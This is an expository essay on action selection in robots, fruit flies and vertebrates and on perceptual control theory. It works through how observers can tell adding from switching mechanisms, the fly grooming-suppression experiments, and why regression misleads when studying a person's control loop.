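We know the Brussels robots add their processes' outputs because Steels published the rule. An observer without the program would have to distinguish this from arbitration by experiment, and collisions with the boxes would be a poor first test. Suppose contact blocked the forward process for one step instead of adding to it. This switching robot's first speeds would still be −5, 2.5 and 6.25, because the forward process was contributing nothing at the moment of impact. The designs diverge only at the next bump, and the switching robot eventually settles at one contact every four steps instead of every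 three. But a switching robot whose contacts subtract 12 instead of 15 also settles at one in three, so an observer who doesn't know the gains can't tell the designs apart by the rhythm of contacts.

A better test would be to vary the speed at which the robot hits the box. In the adding robot, the forward process offsets more of the loss at low speeds, so a robot that arrives at a speed of 10 loses 15 and one that arrives at 4 loses only 12. The switching robot loses the same amount at any speed.

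The two-lamp arrangement distinguishes adding from switching more clearly. With the blue lamp 30 degrees to the left, the yellow lamp 30 degrees to the right and equal gains, a robot that adds the outputs of its processes steers midway between the lamps, while one that switches between processes steers towards one lamp or the other. The lamps must differ in colour so that each drives its own process. Light from two blue lamps would reach the same pair of sensors and mix before any process received it.

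A middle course still doesn't prove that the robot adds its processes' commands together, because a robot that switches between them faster than its motors can respond will also go down the middle. Suppose one process demands a left turn of 30 degrees per second and the other a right turn at the same rate, and the robot alternates between them every 20 milliseconds. If the motors have a time constant of 200 milliseconds (the time they take to cover about 63 per cent of a change in command), the robot never turns faster than about 1.5 degrees per second in either direction, and it appears to drive straight. If it alternated every two seconds, the motors would reach almost the full rate and it would visibly weave.

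A robot can also end up at one lamp without switching between processes. Suppose it adds the pulls of both lamps, and brightness falls with the square of the distance. When the lamps are 30 degrees to either side, a robot that strays slightly left steers back towards the middle. The angle widens as the robot gets closer, and beyond about 35 degrees the nearer lamp's extra brightness outweighs this correction, so the robot veers towards whichever lamp is slightly closer. The observer should therefore measure the course early in the run and ignore the destination.

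Several other measurements would help.

| Measurement | Adding | Slow switching | Fast switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early headings over many runs | One cluster, in the middle | Two clusters, one towards each lamp | One cluster, in the middle |
| Motor commands, recorded every millisecond | Steady | Long stretches of one command | Rapid alternation |
| Dimming one lamp for a few milliseconds | Same small effect whenever it happens | Effect only while that lamp's process is in control | Effect only while that lamp's process is in control |
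| Silencing one process | Course changes at once | No immediate change if the process was blocked | Course changes within a few cycles |

Only the second and third measurements can distinguish adding from fast switching, and both require the experimenter to work on a finer timescale than the motors. Even an accurate overhead recording of the path would not be enough, because adding and fast switching give the same input-output rule once the motors have smoothed the commands.

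Steels mentions a side effect that could serve as another test. When something touches the front and back of the robot at the same time, the two avoidance commands cancel and the robot's movement doesn't change. A robot that arbitrated between front and back contacts would move away from one of them.

### The case for selecting one action

Many engineers thought that an agent with several needs must have a way to choose among them. Wheel speeds can be added, but adding eating to running away does not produce a useful action. Toby Tyrrell made this argument in his Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993), saying that without some arbitration an animal would attempt incompatible actions at the same time and its motor commands would be chaotic.

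Steels's robots avoided the chaos because his team set the strengths carefully. He notes that the influence of touch must be strong enough to make forward movement ineffective. If charging cancelled only half of the forward speed, the robot would creep out of the station as it began to charge. When influences are added, the designer still has to set priorities, but through the choice of gains instead of a rule about which process wins. With many processes, there would be many gains to balance.

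Pattie Maes proposed a selection scheme in which possible actions form a network and pass activation to one another. Perception and motivation feed the network, and one action is selected. The scheme has no central planner or hierarchy. Tyrrell tested it against four others in a simulated world where a small animal had to find food and water, escape predators, keep clean, sleep safely and reproduce. An animal's score was the number of times it mated. Tyrrell ran each scheme 6,600 times across a standard world and three variants.

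| Scheme | How it selects | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | Every need passes graded preferences down to the individual actions, and the strongest action wins | 8.31 |
| Drives | The strongest need wins and alone determines the action | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision structure | One option wins at every level, from needs down to actions | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | Internal "reservoirs" fill over time and influence which need wins | 2.71 |
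| Maes | Activation spreads through a network of actions until one wins | 0.25 |

The winner, Tyrrell's own extension of a design by Rosenblatt and Payton, mixes combining and selecting. It keeps all the needs active until the last moment and then executes one action, which allows for compromises. In one of Tyrrell's diagrams, an animal has a hazard and food nearby. It moves south if it can consider only one need at a time, but west if it combines the preferences of both needs. Tyrrell required a good scheme to be able to find such compromises, and faulted the drives model for lacking this ability.

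The comparison is limited as evidence about adding. Tyrrell assumed that the animal can perform only one action at a time, so he did not test, and could hardly have tested, a scheme like Steels's, which sums motor speeds. A basic version of the winning scheme simply summed preferences and always scored zero, but Tyrrell attributed this to its failure to favour acts that satisfy a need directly, such as eating, over acts that only lead up to them, such as walking towards food. The winner's lead also depended on the world. In the variant with altered perception, the winner scored 3.61 and the hierarchical decision structure 3.48, which is too close to show which was better.

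Maes's low score may be partly due to how her scheme was tested. Tyrrell says it was specified more precisely than the others, which left him less room to interpret it favourably. But he traced most of its failures to the design. Its sensors were binary, so it could not distinguish a little food from a lot, and it reset the winning action's activation to zero, which made it hard for the animal to persist with anything. *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection* (Tyrrell, 1994) sets out these deficiencies and their computational causes separately.

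In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Joanna Bryson then used the same simulated world to argue for more selection, reporting that her own scheme, Edmund, outperformed Tyrrell's winner. On every cycle, Edmund checks a short list of drives, attends to the highest-priority one that the situation has triggered, and takes one action from that drive's plan. It ignores much of what the animal could be responding to and gives up compromise actions. Bryson argues that this loss is worth accepting because an agent that has settled on a strategy has far fewer alternatives to consider, and its designer has fewer interactions to get right.

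Each author's own scheme came first, so these contests may partly measure how much effort went into each entry. Bryson reduced this problem by competing against Tyrrell's own implementation of his scheme. Even so, the results concern which designs are effective and easy to build, and an animal's nervous system need not use the most effective one. Evidence that selection occurs in animals has to come from studying animals, as it does for grooming in fruit flies.

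Counting matings alone would not show whether Edmund or Tyrrell's scheme was running. Compromises are more informative. If an animal regularly takes a course that is second best for each of two needs but best for both together, it is combining preferences somewhere, but this does not show whether it adds them in the motors or adds them first and then selects an action.

### What Steels thought the approach could not do

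In the 1994 paper, Steels claimed only that his principles had led to robust working robots, and he called for larger experiments to test whether they would scale up. He also mentioned an extension in which robots communicated and could explicitly "decide" to leave the station when another robot asked. This used the available energy more efficiently, so adding a decision helped even in this small arena.

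Steels's later paper is more critical. He still argues that much of sensorimotor intelligence may need no internal models, and he cites as a sign of progress Sony's robot dog AIBO, which had about a thousand behaviours closely tied to its sensors. But he says that behaviour-based robots fall far short of human intelligence because they lack representations, things that stand in for other things. The approach has worked for moving about in the world but has failed to address language or episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. He wants populations of robots to develop shared words by playing "language games", in which one robot draws another's attention to an object and both adjust their vocabularies. He hopes that representations made for communication can later serve for thinking and planning, and he does not propose a return to a central planner.

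Tasks that require steps in a certain order are another difficulty. Billing, in *Cognitive Perspectives on Robot Behavior*, says such tasks are very hard to express as direct links from sensing to movement. Some robots manage them, but he describes both the robots and their tasks as typically handcrafted, more like clever examples than solutions to a real problem.

Billing also points out that the line between reacting and planning is less sharp than it looks. A designer can compute every plan in advance and store the results in a table that gives an action for each situation. A robot with this table only reacts, but in the situations the table covers, it makes the same moves as a robot that plans as it goes. An observer could tell the two robots apart only by putting them in a situation the designer left out.

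## Fruit fly grooming: parallel activation with real selection

A fly can't usefully blend its cleaning movements, just as it can't usefully blend eating with running away. Flies clean the head with their front legs and everything behind it with their hind legs, and they do only one of these at a time. This makes grooming a good place to look for selection in an animal.

In *A suppression hierarchy among competing motor programs drives sequential grooming in Drosophila* (2014), Seeds, Ravbar and colleagues shook fruit flies with yellow dust, let them groom, and photographed the dust left on each body part. They examined at least 26 flies at each time point over 35 minutes. The flies cleared their eyes first, then the antennae, abdomen, wings and finally the thorax, the middle section that carries the wings and legs. Flies shaken without dust showed no such order.

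The flies only tended to follow this order. Six dusty flies filmed on video often went back to a part they had already groomed or paused to walk. They also repeatedly stopped to rub their legs together, which removes the dust the legs pick up.

### Two mechanisms that give the same order

In a *chain*, each movement triggers the next:

1. Dust starts eye cleaning.
2. The end of eye cleaning starts antennal cleaning.
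3. The end of antennal cleaning starts abdominal cleaning, and so on to the thorax.

*Parallel activation with suppression* works differently:

1. Dust on each part activates the movement that cleans it, so all five movements are active at once.
2. The most active movement suppresses the others and takes control of the legs.
3. Cleaning removes the dust that drives this movement, so its activation falls.
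4. Another movement becomes the most active and takes over.

Both ideas are older than the fly experiments. William James described chains in 1890, and there is evidence for one in zebra finch song. The parallel idea came from studies of typing. People often swap neighbouring letters, which suggests that they prepare all the letters of a word before the first keystroke.

We can't tell which of the two explanations is right from a record of which movement follows which. Seeds and colleagues think the flies' frequent returns to earlier parts count against a chain, which should run in a stricter order, as birdsong does. That is a fair objection to the simplest chain, but a chain whose links sometimes lead backwards would also produce returns, and one could set the probability of each link to match whatever transitions the flies showed. The movements may also not interact at all, with each starting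 after its own delay.

### Switching movements on and off

To separate these explanations, the team needed to control single movements, so they used flies in which a chosen set of neurons carried a heat-sensitive channel that makes the neurons fire at about 30°C. They examined more than 1,500 such lines of flies and scored 12 in detail. Warming made clean flies groom the head, abdomen, wings or legs, depending on the line, and they kept grooming for at least 25 minutes. Activating the neurons is therefore enough to start a movement, but the neurons are not necessary for it, since silencing them did not stop dusty flies from grooming.

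In the 2014 experiments, the team used heat to drive only one movement at a time and covered the fly in dust to activate the rest. Flies with heat-driven head cleaning left the back of the body dusty. Flies with heat-driven abdominal cleaning cleaned their heads, then moved on to the abdomen and stayed there, leaving the wings and thorax dusty. Heat-driven wing cleaning did little to stop flies from cleaning their heads.

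The flies with heat-driven abdominal cleaning are the most informative. Dust alone drove their head cleaning, yet head cleaning overrode the abdominal cleaning that heat was strongly driving. The suppression is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the heat-sensitive channel.

A chain can explain part of this. If the end of abdominal cleaning triggers wing cleaning, then heat that keeps abdominal cleaning going would leave the wings dusty even without suppression. A better test is to switch a movement on in a clean fly and then switch it off.

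| Manipulation | Chain predicts | Parallel activation with suppression predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Drive abdominal cleaning in a dusty fly | Wings stay dusty, because abdominal cleaning never ends | Wings stay dusty, because abdominal cleaning suppresses wing cleaning |
| Drive abdominal cleaning in a clean fly, then stop | Wing cleaning starts | Wing cleaning does not start |
| Drive abdominal cleaning in a dusty fly, then stop | Wing cleaning starts | Wing cleaning starts, because the wings are the next dirty part |

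Seeds and colleagues rapidly cooled ten flies per line and condition to 18°C, which shut the channel, and watched them for three minutes. Dusty flies resumed grooming at the next dirty part, but in clean flies, stopping one movement did not set off the next. However, clean flies from two of the head-cleaning lines did groom the back of the body more than control flies did after cooling, though less than dusty flies of the same lines.

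A chain could still be consistent with this test if the end of one movement triggered the next only when the next body part was dirty. Later experiments with light make even that version hard to defend. In *Simultaneous activation of parallel sensory pathways promotes a grooming sequence in Drosophila*, Hampel, McKellar and colleagues (2017) used red light instead of dust to activate the sensory neurons that trigger grooming. When they activated only touch neurons on the eyes, flies groomed only their eyes. When they activated sensory neurons on the wings alone, flies groomed their wings straight away, with no earlier movement to trigger it. The light also activated neurons in these flies' halteres, small balancing organs behind the wings, so the wing neurons may not have been solely responsible. When the team activated the eye and wing neurons together, flies groomed their eyes first and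 then their wings.

Hampel and colleagues also tested the idea that each movement has its own delay. They used light to activate sensory neurons all over the body for five seconds at a time. Intact flies groomed their heads while the light was on and the back of the body afterwards. Headless flies groomed the back of the body while the light was still on, so this movement has no long built-in delay. Separate delays also wouldn't explain why an intact fly grooming the back of its body stopped and returned to its head when a new pulse of light began.

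### How the model picks a movement

Seeds and colleagues simulated five cleaning movements. At each step, their program finds the movement with the highest activation, carries it out, and subtracts a fixed amount of dust from the corresponding body part. They set the activation levels in two ways.

In the *gain version*, each body part has its own sensitivity to dust. If *d*ⱼ is the dust on part *j* and *w*ⱼ is its gain, the activation is

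*a*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

with the highest gain for the eyes and the lowest for the thorax.

In the *inhibition version*, all parts are equally sensitive, but each movement inhibits every movement below it in the order:

*a*ⱼ = *d*ⱼ − 0.5(*d*₁ + … + *d*ⱼ₋₁).

When every part carries one unit of dust, the five activations are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.

A small example of the gain version shows why the fly returns to parts it has already cleaned. The simulated fly has only eyes, abdomen and wings to clean, with gains of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Each part starts with one unit of dust, and each bout of cleaning removes 0.15 units. The fly cleans its eyes twice, then the abdomen, the eyes, the abdomen again, and the wings on the sixth bout. It then returns to the abdomen. As dust comes off the higher-priority parts, the activations draw closer together, and the part with the highest activation changes more often.

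Neither version stores the order as a list. The order emerges from the gains or inhibitory connections, together with the dust and the effect of cleaning on what the fly senses next. The fly still selects each movement in this emergent sequence, because at every step one movement uses the legs and the program blocks the others.

Both versions reproduce the sequence, and they can be hard to tell apart. Suppose only the eyes and wings are dirty. In the inhibition version, the fly grooms the wings first when *d*(wings) − 0.5*d*(eyes) is greater than *d*(eyes), which happens when the wings carry more than 1.5 times as much dust as the eyes. A gain version in which the eyes are 1.5 times as sensitive as the wings produces the same choice for every combination of dust levels.

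Zhang, Guo and Simpson (2020), in *Spatial Comparisons of Mechanosensory Information Govern the Grooming Sequence in Drosophila*, used a set-up close to this one. They aimed two beams of light at different parts of a fly's body to activate the touch neurons there independently. The fly's first movement depended on the ratio of the two inputs, so the head's priority seems to depend on how strongly the neurons are driven rather than being absolute. But both versions of the model compare ratios when two parts compete, so this result alone doesn't favour gain over inhibition.

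Comparing all three pairs of body parts would be more informative. In the gain version the thresholds must multiply, so if the abdomen needs 1.5 times the input of the eyes to win, and the wings need 1.5 times the input of the abdomen, then the wings need 2.25 times the input of the eyes. The inhibition version, with the strengths that Seeds and colleagues used, gives 1.5 for all three pairs. Thresholds that didn't multiply would therefore be evidence against a pure gain mechanism, but multiplying thresholds would fit both versions, because one could tune the strengths of inhibition to produce the same pattern.

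Seeds and colleagues also did not simulate the neural circuitry that selects the winning movement. Their program instead uses a ready-made function that returns the largest number in a list. They say that their results do not identify the neural circuits behind the sequence, and they raise the possibility that two movements suppress each other simply because they share neurons that can't drive both at once.

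### What later work has changed

The experiments with light exposed a gap in the 2014 model, in which a movement stays active only as long as there is dust to drive it. Flies went on grooming the back of the body during the minute after the light went off, when nothing was activating the sensory neurons. Hampel and colleagues concluded that the circuits hold a trace of the stimulation for tens of seconds, which lets a suppressed movement start once the earlier one ends. They were also surprised that flies with active eye and wing neurons switched to grooming their wings before the light went off. The eye neurons' effect may have weakened with repeated stimulation, or the drive to groom the wings may have built up.

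Leg rubbing fits the hierarchy less well than the other movements. The 2014 model treats it as a high-priority movement that takes over when enough dust has collected on the legs. When the team used heat to activate leg rubbing, dusty flies failed to clean themselves completely, as the model predicts. But they still cleaned their eyes, and abdominal cleaning was only slightly impaired.

In the preprint *Mechanosensory and command contributions to the Drosophila grooming sequence*, Yoshikawa, Tang and Simpson identified a pair of neurons whose activation makes flies groom the thorax with their hind legs. This grooming normally alternates between sweeps and leg rubs, but amputation experiments indicated that the neurons command only the sweeps. The rubbing starts only if the leg touches the thorax, so one movement leads to the next through physical contact. A fly can therefore use suppression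 to choose which part to clean and a chain-like link between movements while cleaning it.

Other researchers have traced the wiring with electron microscopy. *Somatotopic organization among parallel sensory pathways that promote a grooming sequence* (Eichler and colleagues, 2024) mapped nearly all the touch neurons of the head. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) then traced the neurons that connect to them. Touch neurons from neighbouring places on the head tend to share targets, while those from distant places mostly do not. The targets include a family of 21 neurons on the left side of the brain. Earlier work had shown that three of these are both sufficient and necessary for antennal grooming. These findings are good evidence for one part of the 2014 account, that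 parallel pathways let each body part call up its own movement.

The evidence on suppression is more mixed. If grooming order followed the number of synapses, the fly would start with its proboscis, or mouthpart. The 35 touch neurons from the taste bristles there have 45 per cent of all the head touch neurons' synapses, an average of 1,028 each. The 405 eye neurons in the analysis have only 9 per cent, an average of 18 each, yet the fly grooms its eyes first. These counts omit connections of fewer than five synapses, which excluded another 150 eye neurons, and they don't measure synaptic strength. Still, they make the simplest form of the gain version unlikely.

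Gain could instead depend on inhibition of the touch neurons. Calle-Schuler and colleagues found that most of the input these neurons receive is probably inhibitory, and that 84 per cent of it comes from neurons that the touch neurons excite. Such loops turn down a region's own signal and could help to rank the regions if they differed in strength, but the wiring diagram does not show whether they do. Some inhibitory pathways run between parts of the head. A few go in the direction the hierarchy requires, for example from the eyes to the antennae, but others go the opposite way.

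The dataset covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord, so it can't show how head cleaning suppresses wing cleaning. Calle-Schuler and colleagues say that recordings and targeted interventions are needed to test the circuits they found. As of 2026, the behavioural evidence for suppression is strong, but nobody has shown which neurons carry it out.

Competition also occurs within each cleaning movement. Syed, Ravbar and Simpson (2026), in *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming*, studied inhibitory neurons in the nerve cord that help the legs bend and straighten in turn. Some groups of these neurons inhibit the motor neurons that bend the leg, others inhibit those that straighten it, and the two kinds of group also inhibit each other. Silencing a subset of these inhibitory neurons in headless flies locked the front legs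 of all 22 flies in a bent position. A movement that Seeds and colleagues treat as a single unit, such as "head cleaning", therefore depends on further circuits that alternate between opposing muscles.

### Kismet and the selector that reflexes leave out

People who watched the Didabots thought they had more internal machinery than they did. Observers can also credit an agent with too little. Pfeifer and Bongard admit that their list of reflexes for the robot head Kismet is incomplete.

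Cynthia Breazeal describes the robot in her MIT doctoral thesis, *Sociable Machines* (2000), and sets out the scientific basis of its emotion models in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (2003). The robot's framework combines perception, attention, drives, emotions and expressive acts, and its designers included explicit arbitration to settle conflicts between behaviours. A list of reflexes would leave out this arbitration.

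A visitor who shows Kismet one toy at a time could easily miss it, because the robot has little to arbitrate between, just as dusting only a fly's wings doesn't test suppression. The visitor could instead move a toy slowly on one side of the robot while making a loud noise on the other, then repeat the test after the robot had been alone for a while. If its response changed, fixed reflexes would not be enough to explain the change, though a changing gain might be.

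### A central selector in vertebrates?

In flies, suppression could be spread across the circuits for the individual movements. In 1999 Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney proposed that in vertebrates the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain, act as a specialised selector. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* (2023) summarises the proposed role as a central switch between systems, such as those for feeding and defence, that may need the same muscles at the same moment.

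The anatomy suggests how such a switch could work. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* (2015) describes output neurons in the basal ganglia that constantly inhibit targets across a wide area. Neurons in a region called the striatum can inhibit these output neurons. On the selection hypothesis, an action is selected when a strong signal for it silences the output neurons that inhibit it, while the other actions stay inhibited.

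The case also rests on what a good selector should do. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024) says a selector should favour the most strongly supported action, give it control of the muscles without interference from competing actions, and switch cleanly. A central switch also needs fewer connections. Ten systems that all inhibit one another directly need 10 × 9 = 90 connections, but only 20 if each sends one connection to a switch and receives one back. This is a reason to expect evolution to favour a central selector, but it is not evidence that the basal ganglia are one.

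The main reservation is that the basal ganglia may control how vigorously an animal performs an action that other parts of the brain have already chosen. The same anatomy would suit that role, since partly lifting the inhibition would change a movement's strength or speed. The two hypotheses differ most clearly in what should happen when the output is lost. If the output holds back unwanted actions, competing actions should interfere with one another. If it sets vigour, the animal should still choose the right action but perform it at the wrong speed or size. Surgeons have treated Parkinson's disease by destroying part of an output nucleus, and their patients can generally still choose between actions. This counts against the idea that all selection passes through that nucleus, although the operation leaves some of it intact and the patients' basal ganglia were already diseased.

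## A person steadying a cursor: how a control loop hides the controller

The robots and flies in the earlier cases ran several processes at once, and much of the difficulty was telling those processes apart. A single process can be nearly as hard to identify if it works well. The usual demonstration of this uses only a person, a mouse and a screen.

A person tries to hold a cursor on a fixed mark while the computer adds a smoothly varying random signal to the cursor's position. The cursor drifts away unless the person moves the mouse to counter this signal. The distance between cursor and mark is the *controlled variable*, the sensed quantity that the loop keeps near a target value. The signal is a *disturbance*, an outside influence on the controlled variable. The person never sees the disturbance separately, because the cursor's position combines it with the effect of the mouse.

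William Powers used tasks like this to test perceptual control theory, which he set out in a 1973 book. According to the theory, living things vary their movements as needed to control what they perceive. Someone who tracks well keeps the cursor almost still by moving the mouse around the desk, so the movements are far easier to see than the thing they keep steady. Powers called the resulting mistake the *behavioural illusion*. The psychologist Marken (2014) explains in *Doing Research on Purpose* that people notice the actions that protect a controlled variable but overlook the variable itself, so the actions look like mere responses to outside causes.

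In the first experiment in Jordon's *The behavioral illusion* (1988), 160 people watched an operator hold the letter x steady on a screen for three minutes, while the letter o showed the movements of the mouse. Jordon then asked them which letter best represented the operator's behaviour. Of those who watched uninterrupted tracking, 87.5 per cent chose the o, compared with 80 per cent when the operator let go of the mouse during the second minute. In a second experiment, the observers could interfere by moving one of the letters with a joystick, and the figures fell to 70 and 52.5 per cent.

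Jordon treats the o as the wrong answer because the disturbance dictated its path. That is a little harsh, since the operator did move the mouse. The mistake would be to think the operator chose the path. But the lower figures suggest that people more readily notice what someone is controlling when they see the control lapse or try to disrupt it.

### What the hand's movement reveals

Let *q* be the cursor's distance from the mark, *o* the position of the hand and *d* the disturbance. The mouse setting *k* is how far the cursor moves for each unit of hand movement, and *G* is the person's gain. The loop then has two equations:

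*q* = *k*·*o* + *d*

*o* = −*G*·*q*

The first describes the computer and the second the person. Substituting the first into the second gives *o* = −*G*(*k*·*o* + *d*), and collecting the terms in *o* gives

*o* = −*G*·*d*/(1 + *G*·*k*).

When *G*·*k* is much larger than 1, the 1 hardly matters, *G* cancels, and *o* is close to −*d*/*k*. The cursor's remaining error is *q* = *d*/(1 + *G*·*k*). For a disturbance of 10 units:

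| Person's gain, *G* | Mouse setting, *k* | Hand, *o* | Cursor error, *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | −4.95 | 0.099 |
| 500 | 2 | −4.995 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 4 | −2.49 | 0.050 |

Making the person ten times as responsive changes the hand's movement by less than 1 per cent, while doubling the mouse setting halves the movement. An experimenter who varied the disturbance and recorded the hand would find a very tight relationship with a slope of about −1/2. This slope reflects the mouse setting, but the experimenter might mistake it for a property of the person.

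The shape of the relationship can mislead in the same way. Suppose the computer moves the cursor by the cube of the hand's movement. To cancel a disturbance of 8 the hand must move −2, and to cancel 27 it must move −3, so the experimenter finds that responses grow with the cube root of the stimulus. This curve comes from the software, but the experimenter could easily attribute it to the nervous system. Marken makes the general point that the function relating stimulus to response reflects the feedback connection from the organism's output to its input.

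The small remaining error contains the information about the person. Dividing −*o* by *q* gives 4.95/0.099 = 50 in the first row and 500 in the second. A researcher who dismisses these errors as imperfect performance discards the only measurements in the table that distinguish the two people.

The illusion also depends on good control. If *G* is 0.1 and *k* is 2, the hand moves −0.83 for a disturbance of 10, and doubling *G* makes it −1.43, so the hand's movement depends heavily on the person. Fast disturbances also expose differences between people. In a more realistic model, the hand's velocity is −*K* times the error, so the hand keeps moving until the error is gone. With *k* = 1 and no reaction delay, the ratio of the hand's swing to the disturbance's is *K*/√(*K*² + ω²), where ω is 2π times the number of cycles per second. For a disturbance that takes ten seconds per cycle, people with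 *K* = 5 and *K* = 2.5 per second have ratios of 0.99 and 0.97, which are hard to tell apart. At one cycle per second, the ratios are 0.62 and 0.37.

Marken suspects that many of the causal relationships psychologists report are illusions of this kind. The derivation supports this only where participants have good control of something that the experimenter disturbs. It also doesn't rule out the disturbance as a cause of the hand's movement, since without the disturbance the hand would have stayed where it was. The illusion is to treat the size and shape of the response as properties of the person.

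### When regression gives the wrong sign

If the cursor's errors carry the information, the obvious way to extract it is to record the hand and the cursor, plot one against the other and measure the slope. This works if only the disturbance varies. But hands tremble and attention wanders, so a better model adds internal noise, *n*, to the hand's movement: *o* = −*G*·*q* + *n*. Solving the loop again gives

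*q* = (*d* + *k*·*n*)/(1 + *G*·*k*)

*o* = (*n* − *G*·*d*)/(1 + *G*·*k*).

If the noise and the disturbance are independent, the regression slope of *o* on *q* is

(*k*·var(*n*) − *G*·var(*d*))/(var(*d*) + *k*²·var(*n*)),

where var is the variance. With no noise, the slope is −*G*, which is correct. With no disturbance it is 1/*k*, so the regression measures the effect of the hand on the cursor when the researcher wanted the effect of the cursor on the hand. Most real recordings fall somewhere in between. The next table uses *G* = 50, *k* = 2 and a disturbance with a standard deviation of 1.

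| Standard deviation of noise | Slope of hand on cursor | Correlation, hand and cursor | Correlation, hand and disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −9.6 | −0.43 | −0.9998 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.995 |
| 10 | +0.37 | +0.15 | −0.98 |

In the last row, an analyst would conclude that the person moves the mouse in the direction that makes the error worse, even though the person is cancelling 99 per cent of the disturbance. The noise wouldn't stand out on a recording, because the loop divides its effect on the hand by 101. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 moves the hand by about 0.1, while the disturbance moves it by 0.5.

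A correlation of zero can arise without any noise. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, the computer scientist Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller whose output changes at a rate proportional to the error, with a gain of 100 and a disturbance that varied over about a second. In a run of 1,000 seconds, the output and the sensed quantity had a correlation of 0.002, although each acts directly on the other. The output and the disturbance, which the controller could not sense, had a correlation of −0.999. The first correlation is near zero because the error is proportional to the output's rate of change, and over a long run a bounded quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change.

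Many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume *faithfulness*, roughly that causally connected variables will also be correlated. Kennaway's controller violates this assumption, and collecting more data doesn't help. Measuring most of the disturbance doesn't help much either. In this simulation, the output plus the whole disturbance equals the sensed quantity, so the correlation between that sum and the sensed quantity is 1. When one tenth of the disturbance's variance went unmeasured, the correlation fell to 0.13.

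In the simulation just described, a researcher who compared the error with the output's *velocity*, instead of its position, would find a perfect correlation, with a slope equal in size to the gain of 100. Kennaway therefore goes too far in concluding from such cases that, for a control system nobody has yet recognised as one, correlations between perception and action "must fail to yield any knowledge about how it works". But a researcher studying a person does not know in advance which form of model is right, and internal noise would bring the bias back.

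Control engineers face this problem whenever they have to model a process while its controller is running. One solution is to inject a signal they choose themselves, so they know it is independent of the noise. In the cursor task, they would regress the hand on *d*, which gives a slope of −*G*/(1 + *G*·*k*), and the cursor on *d*, which gives 1/(1 + *G*·*k*). The first slope divided by the second is −*G*, whatever the amount of noise. With the numbers above, the slopes are −0.495 and 0.0099, and their ratio is −50.

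The second slope is tiny, so with noise of 10 it would take about 40,000 independent samples to estimate *G* to within 10 per cent, compared with about 400 when the noise is 1. Engineers can reduce the number of samples needed by injecting faster signals, which the loop suppresses less.

Another approach uses the loop's delay. Noise in the hand now cannot have affected the cursor 0.2 seconds ago, so engineers can fit a model that calculates the hand's current position from the cursor's earlier positions. This gives the right answer only if the model also describes how the noise at one moment relates to the noise at the next. The most direct method is to disconnect the mouse, which sets *k* to 0 and makes the regression slope exactly −*G*. But a person who notices the mouse no longer works may stop tracking or push harder, and the experimenter then measures a different process.

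### The test for the controlled variable

All these methods assume that the researcher already knows what the person is controlling. Powers proposed a procedure for finding out, the *test for the controlled variable*. Applied to the cursor, it goes like this:

1. Guess what the person is holding steady, such as the distance between the cursor and the mark.
2. Choose a disturbance that should change this quantity, and work out how far it would change if nobody opposed it.
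3. Apply the disturbance, keeping it slow and small enough for the person to handle.
4. Compare the actual change with the expected one. If they match, drop the guess. If the quantity changes far less than expected, something is opposing the disturbance.
5. Find what opposes it, here the mouse, and check that the quantity drifts when the mouse stops.
6. Hide the quantity from the person. If it stays steady anyway, the person must be sensing something else.
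7. Repeat with closely related quantities until only one resists every disturbance that should affect it.

In the first row of the earlier table, the expected change is 10 and the actual change is 0.099. Their ratio, 101, equals 1 + *G*·*k*, so the test also measures how strong the loop is.

Steps 5 and 6 matter because steadiness alone is weak evidence of control. Kennaway points out that a nail also holds things in place against a force, and that a ball in a bowl returns to the bottom when pushed. Neither senses anything or draws on a source of energy to oppose the push.

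Step 7 guards against a guess that is nearly right. A thermostat holds steady only the temperature at its own sensor, so if someone puts a candle near it, it turns the heating down and the rest of the room gets colder. An observer who took the room's average temperature to be the controlled variable would find that it falls when it should have stayed the same. Kennaway uses the example to warn of another mistake, which is to look for a candle detector in the furnace because the furnace works less when the candle is present.

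Sometimes two candidate variables are so closely related that the person's actions keep both steady. In one version of the cursor task, the person keeps the cursor level with a moving target that can be some distance to the side. The person may be controlling the vertical distance between the two or the angle of the line that joins them. Reducing one reduces the other, but the angle also depends on the horizontal gap. A vertical error of 10 pixels tilts the line by 5.7 degrees across a gap of 100 pixels, but by only 0.6 degrees across a gap of 980. A person who controls the angle should therefore track less well as the gap widens.

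Two people were tested with gaps from 0 to 980 pixels, and both tracked worse across wider gaps. A simulated controller of the angle reproduced the decline very closely (an average *R*² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit), while a controller of the distance did much less well (0.51). The distance model could also match the data if it ignored errors below a threshold that grew with the gap, but this requires four extra parameters, one for each widening of the gap. The angle model predicts the decline without any, although it tracked better than the people did at every gap. The angle is the better explanation, but it is not settled, because only two people were tested and the distance model can also be made to fit.

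### Predicting one person's hand

We can know what someone controls without knowing how they control it. *Models and their worlds* (Bourbon and Powers, 1993) compares three models of a person who makes a cursor follow a target. A stimulus-response model calculates the hand's position from the stimulus, using the regression line from an earlier run. A "cognitive" model issues the commands that produced the right result before. A control model moves the hand according to the current gap between cursor and target.

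The experimenters set the control model's parameters while the target moved regularly, and then kept them fixed. Next they made the target move irregularly, and after that they added a hidden disturbance to the cursor. A model that replays stored commands fails when the target stops following its old pattern. A model in which the hand responds only to the target's position fails when the disturbance moves the cursor, because it cannot correct for the disturbance. The control model predicts a specific path for the hand in each condition, and Powers reports that the person's hand followed these paths closely.

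The control model could easily have failed this test, since the person was free to move the hand in any way. The rival models' failure is less impressive because Bourbon and Powers built those models themselves. They say their versions keep the core assumptions of the popular theories, and they invite critics to supply better ones. A cognitive model that watched the cursor and revised its commands would also have coped with the disturbance. The experiment is therefore evidence against models whose commands ignore the cursor, but not against models that combine planning with feedback.

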